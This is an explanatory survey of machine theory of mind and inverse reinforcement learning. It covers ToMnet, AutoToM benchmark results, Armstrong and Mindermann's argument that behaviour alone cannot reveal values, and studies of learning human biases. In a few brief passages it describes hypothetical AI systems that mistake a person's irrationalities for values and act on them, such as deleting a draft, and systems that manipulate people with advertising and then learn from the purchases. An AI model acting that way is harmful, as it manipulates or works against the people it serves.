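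*Learning from other minds* makes the broader case for planning models. It argues that researchers who treat other people's behaviour as a simple cue to reward underestimate human social learning, because people can draw flexible inferences from a single observation. The student's one walk is an example. A cue-based learner would probably need to see him at lunch on many days, including some when the Mexican truck was there.

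### Learning the theory from examples

In all these models, researchers wrote the rule that links goals and beliefs to actions. Rabinowitz and colleagues instead built an observer network, ToMnet, to learn that rule. Its "character net" condenses records of what an agent did on earlier occasions into a short list of numbers. A "mental state net" does the same for what the agent has done so far on the present occasion. A "prediction net" uses both lists and the current state of the grid to predict the agent's next move, which objects it will pick up, and where it will go.

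Rabinowitz and colleagues train the three parts together on many different agents. What the network learns about agents in general works as a prior, which it updates for each agent using that agent's list of numbers. In their simplest test, each agent moved at random but with its own fixed tendencies, such as nearly always going left. After training on 1,000 such agents, the network's predictions about new ones came close to the best that Bayes' rule allows. It had learned something like Bayesian updating, although no one had programmed the rule into it.

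To study false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents that could see only part of their grid, while the observing network could see all of it. The network learned, without labels for the agents' beliefs, that the agents might act on beliefs that were no longer true. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained it to state those beliefs explicitly. They could do this because the agents were programs they had also trained to estimate where objects were. Researchers have no such direct record of what a person like Ben thinks is in the tin.

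Here the observer knows more than the agent, whereas in the problem of the boxes and the frog, the expert knew more than the learner and the learner went wrong by ignoring this. Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that the agent's policy may then be far from optimal, so the observer should predict what the agent will do without imitating it. Ben's robot is in the same position whenever it can read a label that he hasn't read.

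The drawback of these networks is that they need a lot of data. Jara-Ettinger estimates that infant-level goal inference would take 32 million training examples, and adds that such networks don't generalise well to new tasks or environments. The comparison with hand-written planners is a little unfair, since Baker and colleagues gave theirs the layout of the maze, the cost of each step and the assumption that aliens are roughly rational, while the network had to learn all of that from examples. Evolution may also have given human infants some of this knowledge.

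Cuzzolin and colleagues also have a more basic objection to relying on learning alone. They cite Mindermann and Armstrong's result that behaviour alone doesn't reveal preferences. This is a problem for a network that has to infer what Ben wants, but not for one that only has to predict which tin he will take next.

### Language models and inverse planning

Jara-Ettinger suggested combining the two approaches. A trained network would quickly generate some plausible mental states, and an explicit planning model would then refine them. Language models turned out to be good at the first step, and by 2025 several groups had built similar systems.

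*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) answers questions about what a character in a story or video wants or believes. A language model first lists the state of the world and what the character did and said. It then proposes a few hypotheses for anything it can't observe directly, such as what the character saw, believed or wanted. It also estimates the probabilities that link them, such as how likely someone with a given goal and belief is to act as the character did. The system combines these estimates using Bayes' rule.

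AutoToM also adjusts how much of the mind it models. It starts with the fewest mental states that could be enough to answer the question. It scores the model higher when the answer is more certain and lower for each mental state included. If the score is too low, the system adds something, such as a goal, a belief or an earlier moment in the story, and tries again.

In one of the test stories, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey then damages them without her knowing, and she starts to arrange them into a bouquet. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. The system starts with the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believes. It can't determine whether she saw the damage, so it gives each answer a probability of 0.5. This is too uncertain, so it adds her goal and action. She wants a beautiful bouquet and is using these roses, which suggests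 that she thinks they are fresh.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on five benchmarks with GPT-4o as its language model and compared it with GPT-4o answering directly. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.0 | 88.3 |
| BigToM | 82.4 | 86.9 |
| MMToM-QA | 44.0 | 75.5 |
| MuMA-ToM | 63.6 | 81.4 |
| Hi-ToM | 50.0 | 72.5 |
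| Overall | 63.4 | 80.9 |

The gain is largest on MMToM-QA, which combines video with text and has exceptionally long contexts. It is smallest on BigToM, the source of the story about Kavya, where Gemini 2.0 Pro, without any explicit inference, did about as well as AutoToM. Much stronger language models have appeared since GPT-4o was released in 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of how much inverse planning would help a current one.

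Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of AutoToM that always used the same fuller model, in which the character has a goal and acts on beliefs formed from partial observations. It did well where that model suited the questions, as on MMToM-QA, but elsewhere it generalised poorly, and it used much more computing. When people assigned AutoToM a suitable model for each benchmark, it scored 82.7 overall, barely above the 80.9 it scored when it selected models automatically. So a learner can do worse by attributing more mental states than a situation calls for, at least when a language model has to estimate all the probabilities.

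AutoToM still sometimes generates hypotheses unrelated to the question, misestimates probabilities when several hypotheses are similar, or leaves out a relevant mental state. Anyone can check how the planner in Baker's maze turns goals into actions, because the rule is a formula, whereas AutoToM relies on whatever its language model has learned about people. AutoToM does display the hypotheses and probabilities it used.

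*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) also combines a language model with inverse planning, and raises the concern that deep learning systems may use shortcuts to pass theory-of-mind tests. Explicit inference makes some shortcuts easier to spot, but a language model could still use one when estimating a probability. *MindZero* (2026) leaves more of the process to learning, since its models learn to produce the hypotheses themselves.

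All these benchmarks have answer keys. A question about Kavya's roses has one right answer because somebody wrote the story that way. But Ben's robot has to learn what he cares about over many suppers, and nobody can give it the correct answer to check its guesses against.

### Is inverse reinforcement learning already a theory of mind?

Jara-Ettinger argues that psychologists can describe theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning. In everyday psychology, beliefs and desires together produce intentions, which lead to actions. This closely parallels reinforcement learning, where a model of the world and a reward function together produce a policy, which leads to actions. Inferring mental states from behaviour would then mean working back from actions to the world model and reward function that produced them.

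Much depends on how IRL is defined. Jara-Ettinger's definition includes inferring the person's model of the world as well as the reward function, while the learners of Ng and Russell and of Ramachandran and Amir infer only the reward function. This narrower, standard IRL attributes goals to Ben but usually assumes that his beliefs are true, so it reaches only the goals level. The goals-only robot, which could not interpret the label, was doing standard IRL.

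Some psychologists wouldn't call that a theory of mind. Baker and colleagues took the structure of their maze models from an account by Gergely, Csibra and others of how infants understand actions. On that account, infants relate an action to a goal and to the obstacles in the way, and expect the action to be efficient. Baker and colleagues describe it as "non-mentalistic", since the goal is just an object or a place and the infant doesn't have to represent anybody's thoughts. A robot could likewise use standard IRL without representing anybody's thoughts.

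Some versions of IRL, such as the food-truck model, do include beliefs, but Jara-Ettinger thinks they represent them in the wrong form. They usually describe a person's beliefs with a probability for every possible state of the world, so a hypothesis about Ben's beliefs would have to cover every tin in the shop. People infer only the beliefs that matter. If Sally takes a sip from a coffee cup and spits out leftover wine, we conclude that she didn't know about the wine, without wondering whether she knows the speed of sound. Jara-Ettinger suggests that a machine could start by assuming that other people believe what it believes, and then look for important exceptions, such as Ben's belief about the tin.

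Jara-Ettinger also finds gaps in using a reward function to represent goals. A reward function gives each state of the world a number, which is enough to predict where someone will go next but doesn't show how their desires fit together. Ben may want coffee only after he has eaten. He may like coffee with sugar but neither on its own, or he may like coffee and milk but not in the same cup. Jara-Ettinger describes newer models that build desires from simpler parts, the way words form a sentence, and derive a reward function from them in each context. These models also produce human-like inferences.

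Systematic errors are even harder to account for. In the standard formula, all mistakes are independent random noise governed by β. Suppose Ben takes the anchovies on three trips in a row without looking at the label. If a tuna-lover makes this mistake with probability 0.05 on each trip, independently, the robot should be 99.9% sure that Ben likes anchovies. But if 5% of tuna-lovers always grab whatever is at eye level, the second and third tins add almost no evidence, and the probability stays at about two thirds.

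## Why behaviour alone does not determine what a person values

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, as with the tuna-lover who always grabs the tin at eye level. Most of this ambiguity is minor or can be resolved, but one kind is serious and cannot be resolved.

### Ambiguity that more watching can cure

Some of the ambiguity is only a matter of units. Suppose Ben scores a slice of cake at 2 and a salad at 1. If he scored them at 20 and 10, or at 102 and 101, he would make the same choices and want the same help. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this ambiguity representational and consider it superficial. The units would matter, though, if the robot had to weigh Ben's wants against somebody else's.

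A similar ambiguity arises when people are noisily rational. Someone who prefers cake by 2 units and has a rationality parameter β of 1 takes it 88% of the time, and so does someone who prefers it by 1 unit and has a β of 2. The robot therefore can't tell from Ben's choices whether he has a strong preference and chooses less reliably, or a weaker preference and chooses more reliably. He prefers cake in both cases, so the robot would bring him the same lunch.

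The other ordinary ambiguity comes from seeing too few situations. If the cake is always nearest the till, Ben may want cake or just whatever is nearest, and moving the cake would help to show which. Amin and Singh let the learner choose the environments in which it observes, and the number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the target precision. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a related result for agents whose choices are noisy in a known way. An observer can recover such an agent's reward function up to a constant by seeing it act in sufficiently different environments or with two different degrees of patience.

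Both methods require the learner to know already how wants turn into actions. Amin and Singh assume that the demonstrator acts optimally, and Cao and colleagues assume that the learner knows the form of the noise in the demonstrator's actions. Real people also have habits and biases that the learner doesn't know about.

### A planner and a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) considers what happens when the learner doesn't know how rational the person is. It describes a person as a pair (p, R), where p is a planner and R is a reward function. The reward function gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

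They also give the learner a large advantage. It knows Ben's whole policy, including what he would do in situations that never come up. It can already predict him perfectly, so it has nothing to learn by watching him.

For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π (Theorem 1). This holds because p can be the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. Conversely, for any planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so, by definition.

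Ben's behaviour is therefore compatible with every reward function, and it rules out only the planners that could never produce it. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial and compare the result to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. In Bayesian terms, the learner can't calculate the probability of Ben's behaviour given his values until somebody supplies a probability for each planner.

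### Cake or salad

Suppose Ben eats at a canteen that offers cake and salad, and he takes the cake every day. At least four explanations fit.

| Who Ben might be | What he values | How he chooses | What would help him |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rational cake-lover | Cake | Takes what he values most | Bringing him cake |
| A perfectly irrational cake-hater | Salad | Takes what he values least | Bringing him salad |
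| A man with no preferences | Neither | Takes cake regardless | Nothing, since either plate will do |
| A tempted man | His health, and so salad | Takes whatever looks sweetest | Keeping cake out of sight |

All four predict that he will take cake tomorrow. A wrong guess about his values could do more harm than copying him would. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that a system trained on behaviour may mistake irrationalities for values and then optimise for them. If Ben is the tempted man, a robot that made this mistake might fill his fridge with cake. A machine can also cause the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from their purchases that they really like the product.

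Observing Ben in more varied situations does not settle what he values. Suppose the canteen moves the cake behind a counter, and Ben eats salad without complaint. Later he asks the robot not to bring any cake home. Most people would conclude that he is tempted by cake. But he might simply enjoy cake when it is in front of him, dislike queuing, and also enjoy a house without cake. However Ben behaves, a reward function that gives 1 to each thing he does and 0 to everything else also fits his behaviour. People would be right to dismiss that explanation as silly, but only because they already have a view of what people are like.

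Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how costly ignorance of R could be. They measure this by regret, the difference between what the best policy would earn under R and what the chosen policy earns. By a theorem they take from Everitt and colleagues, every policy π satisfies

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Whatever the robot does, some set of values would make its regret at least half as bad as the worst possible. Say that the right lunch scores 1 and the wrong one −1, so the worst possible regret is 2. A robot that always serves cake has a regret of 2 if Ben is the cake-hater. A robot that tosses a coin scores 0 on average, so its expected regret is never more than 1, and no other policy can guarantee less. This is the worst case over every conceivable set of values. If cake-haters are very rare, serving cake has a much lower expected regret, but a robot that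 relies on this is making an assumption about people.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

In other fields, too, endlessly many theories fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. They then construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy π:

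- The indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere. The person wants nothing and follows π anyway.
- The greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else. The person wants exactly what he does at each moment.
- The anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function. The person hates everything he does and does it for that reason.

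The degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any compatible pair. A short program can produce π from any compatible pair by applying p to R, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. Each degenerate pair is π plus a little code. If the shortest program for π takes a billion bits and the extra code takes a thousand, no compatible pair can be shorter than the degenerate ones by much more than a thousand bits.

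Even a learner that has found the sensible pair, (p, R), faces another pair that fits equally well. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p does with its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The flipped pair (−p, −R) adds only a couple of minus signs, but a robot that adopted it would work against everything Ben wants.

A couple of minus signs could be enough for a simplicity prior to strongly favour one pair over the other, but the programming language determines which pair needs them. A common simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit, so a ten-bit advantage gives odds of about a thousand to one. Engineers often write costs to be minimised instead of rewards to be maximised, and in a language built around costs, the flipped pair could be the shorter one.

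The choice of language matters in another way. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language that gives the sensible pair the code 0 and every other pair an extremely long code. They therefore limit their result to "reasonable" languages, which can express a few basic operations briefly, such as negating both halves of a pair. This restriction seems fair, because a language in which human values have a short code already has a theory of people built into it.

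The weaker part of the argument is their claim that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, which they conjecture but do not prove. One reason they give is that a sensible account has to quantify people's biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also note that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer values from behaviour in several thousand years of trying.

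Critics have objected that this only shows the sensible pair to be complex, when the question is whether it is more complex than the simplest program for the behaviour. The policy already includes how much more people will pay for chocolate, since that is something they do. If wants and planning produce Ben's behaviour, the shortest program for it may contain them as parts. The degenerate pairs add code to that program, so they could be slightly longer than the sensible pair. This is a good objection to the conjecture, but choosing the simplest pair would still not be a reliable way to find out what Ben wants. The flipped pair would be about as simple as the sensible one, and nothing in the program would mark one part as what Ben wants and another as his mistakes.

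Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the man with no preferences, because simulating him takes no longer than running π. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would admit mixtures, such as a man who wants nothing in half of all situations and wants exactly what he does in the other half.

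### What a perfect predictor lacks

Predicting Ben's behaviour perfectly is therefore not enough to determine what he values. This doesn't matter if a system only has to fill a tray as he would. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when engineers use IRL for imitation, the preferences it infers don't have to be the person's real ones. But to help Ben, a robot must infer R, which requires an assumption about how his mind works. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption.

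The assumption can be simple, and the designers can build it into the robot so that it doesn't have to discover anything about minds for itself. "People mostly take what they want" is enough to rule out the cake-hater, but it also rules out the tempted man. Treating mistakes as random noise doesn't help, because he makes the same mistake every day. To be able to recognise him, the robot has to model systematic errors, which requires a much richer theory of Ben.

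In some fields, it is probably accurate enough to assume that people are roughly rational. Travellers make mistakes, for example, but few regularly drive to places they don't want to go. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe an IRL system built on 110 million Google Maps trips, which learned how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. They report that its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

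Rawat and Rust also compare IRL with a branch of economics that infers preferences from choices over time. The two fields use closely related formulas but can explain the apparent noise in people's choices differently. Suppose Ben takes cake on nine days out of ten and salad on the tenth. In the economic models, he always picks the best option, and his choices look random only because he knows things that the observer doesn't. He prefers salad on the tenth day, perhaps because he had a heavy breakfast. If he is instead noisily rational in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, the salad was a mistake. Both explanations can give the same probabilities for his choices, but a robot that brings him cake every day is wrong one day in ten under the economic explanation and always right under the other.

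*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also shows how an observer's assumptions affect what it can infer, in this case about someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the person's average shortfall eventually disappears, it can infer the person's preferred action in each situation but generally nothing more. It might learn that Ben likes cake best without learning whether he prefers salad to soup. If it assumes that the person is noisily rational, it can limit the error in its estimate of the whole reward function, to a degree that depends on how often the person encounters each situation. The paper acknowledges that this second assumption is unrealistic, because a perfectly noisily rational person would need to know exactly how good every option is.

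*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) assumes rational inattention: people attend to information only when it is worth the effort. This might describe Ben at the tin shelf, if he skips the labels because reading them is a nuisance. The method can check whether his choices are consistent with the assumption. If they are, it produces a range of possible answers for what he values and how much effort attention takes him.

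*Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) concerns groups of people. In one of its examples, a person of a given type can distinguish two options only if they are far enough apart in his order of preference. The types run from fully rational to fully random. Under this assumption, an economist can work out what share of the population belongs to each type from how often people choose each option. None of the types deliberately picks the worst option, so the model excludes the cake-hater before anyone collects data.

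### Where the assumptions could come from

People infer what others want all the time, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to them too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation.

Their own evidence suggests that this agreement has limits. They cite one study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles. People may agree mainly on easy cases, such as whether someone who drops a cup meant to break it. They may also agree because they have similar minds and imagine themselves in the other person's place. Doing this means assuming that the other person is like oneself, which is a poor assumption for a robot to make about Ben.

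*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) considers whether a machine could learn the missing assumptions from text. In the optimistic scenario, designers label a few examples, perhaps one case of a bias and the statement that people are at least weakly rational. The machine then has a rough idea of what a preference is, so it can use psychology papers, Wikipedia and fiction to learn more. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are too tangled for a few examples to separate, because the brain often reuses the same machinery for different purposes. Moral feelings about purity, for example, draw on disgust. The machine would then learn nothing from a psychology paper except that a human had written it.

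The theorem also applies to text by default, because writing and speaking are behaviour. Suppose Ben says over lunch that he really should eat less cake. He may want to eat less and be admitting a weakness, or he may be happy eating cake and just making polite conversation. A listener needs a theory of mind to tell which, and that is what the machine was supposed to learn from the text. Armstrong argues that greater intelligence wouldn't solve this problem, just as it wouldn't help an image classifier whose training pictures had the wrong labels.

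Language models now provide some evidence for the optimistic scenario, at least in ordinary cases. Even GPT-4o on its own correctly answered most of Zhang and colleagues' questions about characters' mental states. A model that could predict how people would judge Ben's lunches would have learned, in effect, how people separate wants from mistakes. The theorem would still hold, because somebody would have to decide that the robot should treat those judgements as roughly true of Ben. That decision is also a normative assumption, though one that can be stated in a single sentence. The assumption would be less useful in unusual cases where people's judgements conflict.

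In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Ben might take cake every day and still be pleased when the robot brings him salad. His underlying preferences should be the same in both cases, so the difference may come from a bias, such as people's tendency to be more impatient in what they do than in what they endorse. Comparing the two could help the robot tell the tempted man from the cake-lover, but Ben might also approve of salad just to look sensible. The robot would still need an assumption about which response is closer to his values. Martin accepts that designers would have to label some biases, though perhaps far fewer.

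*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* summarises another of Armstrong's proposals, in which a machine would collect a person's simple judgements that one thing is better than another, together with the mental model the person was using at the time. It would then combine them into a utility function, starting with the person's preferences about his own preferences, so the tempted man's wish not to want cake would count before his desire for it. The commenter is sympathetic but compares his own view to the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat hand-designed ones.

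A machine might also examine how the person makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a very strong poker hand. Bob can beat it only with two particular cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and trust his confidence. The two goals are exact opposites in this situation, but her call fits both. Her decision procedure would distinguish them, because if she wants the money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, whereas if she wants to flatter Bob, she estimates it from his behaviour and calls if it is below half.

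This works only if the part of the procedure labelled "chance of winning" really represents that, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled. In a second post, *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong imagines having the complete algorithm of a mind with no names on its parts. An observer could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" between two parts without changing what the mind does. Further assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, would narrow the possible labellings.

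A commenter on that post thought that a machine might find preferences without such help. When two hockey teams switch ends for the second period, a description that includes their aims needs much less change than a description of their movements. A machine that searches for short descriptions would therefore favour ones that include aims. Armstrong replied that this approach may seem simple to people only because they already have a theory of mind, and that researchers should test it. The grid-world network of Rabinowitz and colleagues, which learned agents' preferences unprompted, gives the commenter some support. But those agents went after the objects they preferred, so the network was not tested on a case like the cake-lover and the cake-hater.

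## What happens when the model of the person is wrong

To learn what a person values, a robot needs some assumption about how that person's wants lead to actions. Any assumption simple enough to program will be false of the person at least some of the time, and a model whose assumptions are false of the person is called misspecified. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The robot's conclusion about her wishes depends on the kind of mistake it expects her to make.

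- Planning fallacy. People tend to underestimate how long a task will take. On this account she wanted to submit on time and misjudged the work, so an assistant could help by getting her to start sooner.
- Random noise. The learner can't tell which way she went wrong. She may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.
- Impatience. She gives too much weight to whatever is close at hand, so the learner may conclude that she enjoys late nights of writing. Shah and colleagues imagine a system deleting her draft so that she can have the "joy" of writing it again.

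All three accounts fit her behavior. The most damaging one is also psychologically richer than random noise, so adding psychology to a model doesn't automatically make it safer.

### Writing the mistakes into the model

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a learner that allows for two kinds of systematic error, false beliefs and plans that people later abandon. It models the abandoned plans with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is how impatient the person is. With k = 1 per day, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both offers are thirty days further off, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the $110, but on the thirtieth day he changes his mind and takes the $100.

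His behaviour also depends on whether he foresees the temptation. Suppose the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe passes a donut shop. A "naive" planner assumes he will still want the cafe when he reaches the donut shop, so he takes the short route and ends up eating donuts. A "sophisticated" planner knows he would give in, so he takes a longer route. The naive planner's route is hard to explain without temptation, because if he had wanted donuts all along, he could have gone to an identical shop closer to where he started.

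The learner assigns probabilities to many combinations of wants, beliefs, impatience and noise, and updates them by Bayes' rule. After the naive walk, it concludes that the person is either very erratic or naive. If he is naive, he must like the cafe better than donuts, but not by much, or he would have resisted the donuts. The long way round is more ambiguous. If it also leads to a noodle shop that is closed, he may have been avoiding donuts, or he may have wanted noodles without knowing about the closure, so the learner keeps both explanations.

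In another test, the person eats donuts twice and goes to the cafe once. The learner assigns a probability of 0.59 to him preferring the cafe. A version that doesn't model temptation infers that he prefers donuts and has to treat the cafe visit as noise.

Evans and colleagues showed the same three meals to 50 people, and only 27 of them (54%) also said that he preferred the cafe. This is weak evidence that people agree with the learner, but it suggests that many don't simply count meals. In another experiment, 120 people rated explanations of the two walks and gave the highest ratings to yielding to temptation and avoiding it. But they had already seen the person choose the cafe twice before. People without that background, who wrote their own explanations, more often mentioned false beliefs or plain preferences. The learner also rated those explanations above temptation.

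As in the maze experiments, the comparison is only with human judges. But the results show that a learner can recognise that the man at the canteen is tempted if someone has built temptation into its model of him.

### Learning the mistakes from data

Designers can only build a person's mistakes into the model if they know about them. Shah and colleagues tried to have the learner infer the person's planner, including its biases, from behaviour. Because behaviour alone cannot separate a planner from a reward function, they had to add assumptions. They assumed throughout that a person plans the same way in similar environments. In one version they also assumed that the learner knows what the person wants in some tasks, and in another that the person is close to optimal.

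Shah and colleagues used programs as demonstrators, moving through 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One program planned optimally. Two were biased toward nearby rewards, one naively and one with foresight. Another planned only a few steps ahead. Of the last two, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it and the other was underconfident. Each of the six ran with and without random noise, for twelve demonstrators in total.

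The learner modelled the planner with a neural network whose structure imitates the standard calculation of a best plan. Given a grid and its rewards, the network outputs a policy. When the learner knew some of the rewards, it worked in two steps:

1. It took 7,000 grids with known rewards and adjusted the network until its policies matched the demonstrator's. The network now approximated the demonstrator's planner.
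2. It kept the network fixed. For 1,000 other grids, it adjusted its guess about the rewards until the network produced the policy it had observed.

When the learner knew none of the rewards, it first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent. It used this network to guess the rewards, then adjusted the network and the guess together to fit the demonstrations.

Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much reward a robot would earn if it planned perfectly for the rewards the method had inferred. The table gives averages of their results as percentages of the maximum.

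| How the learner modelled the demonstrator | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed optimal | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network, assumed noisily rational | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network, learned with some rewards known | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network, learned with no rewards known | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Near-exact planning, assumed optimal | 96 | 48 | 72 |

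Learning the planner did better on average than assuming either optimality or noisy rationality. But much of the advantage came from not having to know in advance whether the demonstrator was noisy. For demonstrators without noise, the learned planners did no better than the network that assumed optimality. The clearest benefit for biased demonstrators came when they were noisy and tempted by nearby rewards. In that case, with some rewards known, the learned planner scored about 99%, compared with about 76% for the network that assumed noisy rationality.

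In the last row, where the demonstrator is optimal, near-exact planning scored 98%, while the two learning methods scored 87% and 88% because their network only approximates the calculation. Near-exact planning also did better for the five biased demonstrators without noise, although it wrongly treated them as optimal. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works so well here because a biased walker often still ends up at the best square, and a robot that has identified this square can go there and stay.

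They conclude that approximating the planning does more harm than learning the biases does good. This is true for the demonstrators without noise, but for a noisy, otherwise unbiased demonstrator, near-exact planning scored only 9%, while both learning methods scored 91%. Near-exact planning that allows for noise would be a better test of their conclusion.

The learner that adjusted the network and the rewards together needed the initial training on an optimal agent. Without that training, it earned about 3% of the maximum reward, yet it predicted demonstrators' actions better than any other method when the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same. It predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions correctly, compared with 26% for near-exact planning, even though near-exact planning inferred the rewards almost perfectly. A designer who chose between these methods by predictive accuracy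 would therefore have chosen the one that had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted.

### When irrational people reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an irrational person is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one. In one of their simulations, a driver has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges in much the same way however much she cares about speed, so her driving reveals almost nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed goes off the road to overtake the car in front, while one who cares less merges normally.

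The simulation had four possible sets of preferences. After watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, a robot with the correct model of her had a log loss of 1.383, about the same as guessing. For a driver who planned three steps ahead, the loss was 0.690, which corresponds to giving the true preferences a probability of about one half instead of one quarter.

Random noise in a person's choices can help a robot learn their preferences. If Ben always takes cake over salad, the robot learns only that he prefers cake. If he takes it 70% of the time, and the robot knows how noisy his choices are, it can also estimate how strong the preference is.

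Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments. For seven of them, at least one strength of the bias made the person easier to learn from than a rational person, if the robot had enough data and knew the bias exactly. Other strengths of the bias made learning harder.

When the robot treated biased people as noisily rational, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because he can't see the large one further away. A robot that assumes he is noisily rational concludes that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

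These results look worse than those of Shah and colleagues partly because Chan and colleagues measured error with log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. In an environment with 64 possible sets of preferences, a robot that treats them all as equally likely has a log loss of about 4.2. If it becomes convinced of the wrong answer and gives the right one a probability of 0.001, its loss rises to 6.9. Shah's robots could be wrong about most of the grid and still score well if they found the best square. Confidence matters more if the robot decides whether to ask Ben before acting.

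The robot didn't need a perfect model, though. When it knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong, in many cases it still did much better than when it assumed noisy rationality. It also did better even when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, planning only a few steps ahead and steeply discounting later rewards. This suggests that Ben's robot could benefit from knowing he tends to grab tins at eye level, even if it misjudges how often he does it.

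### How small errors become large ones

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a nearly correct model of a person can lead to very wrong conclusions about what the person wants. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering, they showed that one can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward function is very different from the one the learner infers.

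The invented person has to be rather strange. In the example, he chooses a number between 0 and 1. For some of the things he might want, his bias makes him a billion times more likely to pick a number in a tiny interval around the one the learner happened to record. The interval can be so small that his overall behaviour barely changes, but the recorded choice misleads the learner completely. A real person's biases are unlikely to line up with the data like this.

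Hong and colleagues then proved a more encouraging result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average gap between the person's policy and the model's

The gap is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, averaged over the situations the person visits. The result requires a condition called strong log-concavity, and c measures how strongly it holds. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never cause him to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where this condition fails, even though it sounds natural.

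Even when the condition holds, the guarantee can be very loose. One formula limits the gap when the model has the wrong discount factor, the number that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. With five possible actions, rewards of at most 1, a true factor of 0.90 and an assumed factor of 0.91, the formula allows a gap of about 11. Even if a person always took the same action and the model expected all five equally often, the gap would be only about 1.6. The limit shrinks as the model improves, but here it is too loose to be a useful estimate of the error.

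The experiments were more reassuring. In grid worlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, smaller errors in the model of the person went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues also recorded landings by ten people and trained a clone to imitate them. These people tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the researchers moved the learner's model from a near-optimal player towards this clone, the learner inferred the reward more accurately. But it only had to infer one number, the position of the landing pad, and human values have many more dimensions.

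Hong and colleagues got similar results for a simulated player who was still learning the game, the kind of person that *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* models explicitly.

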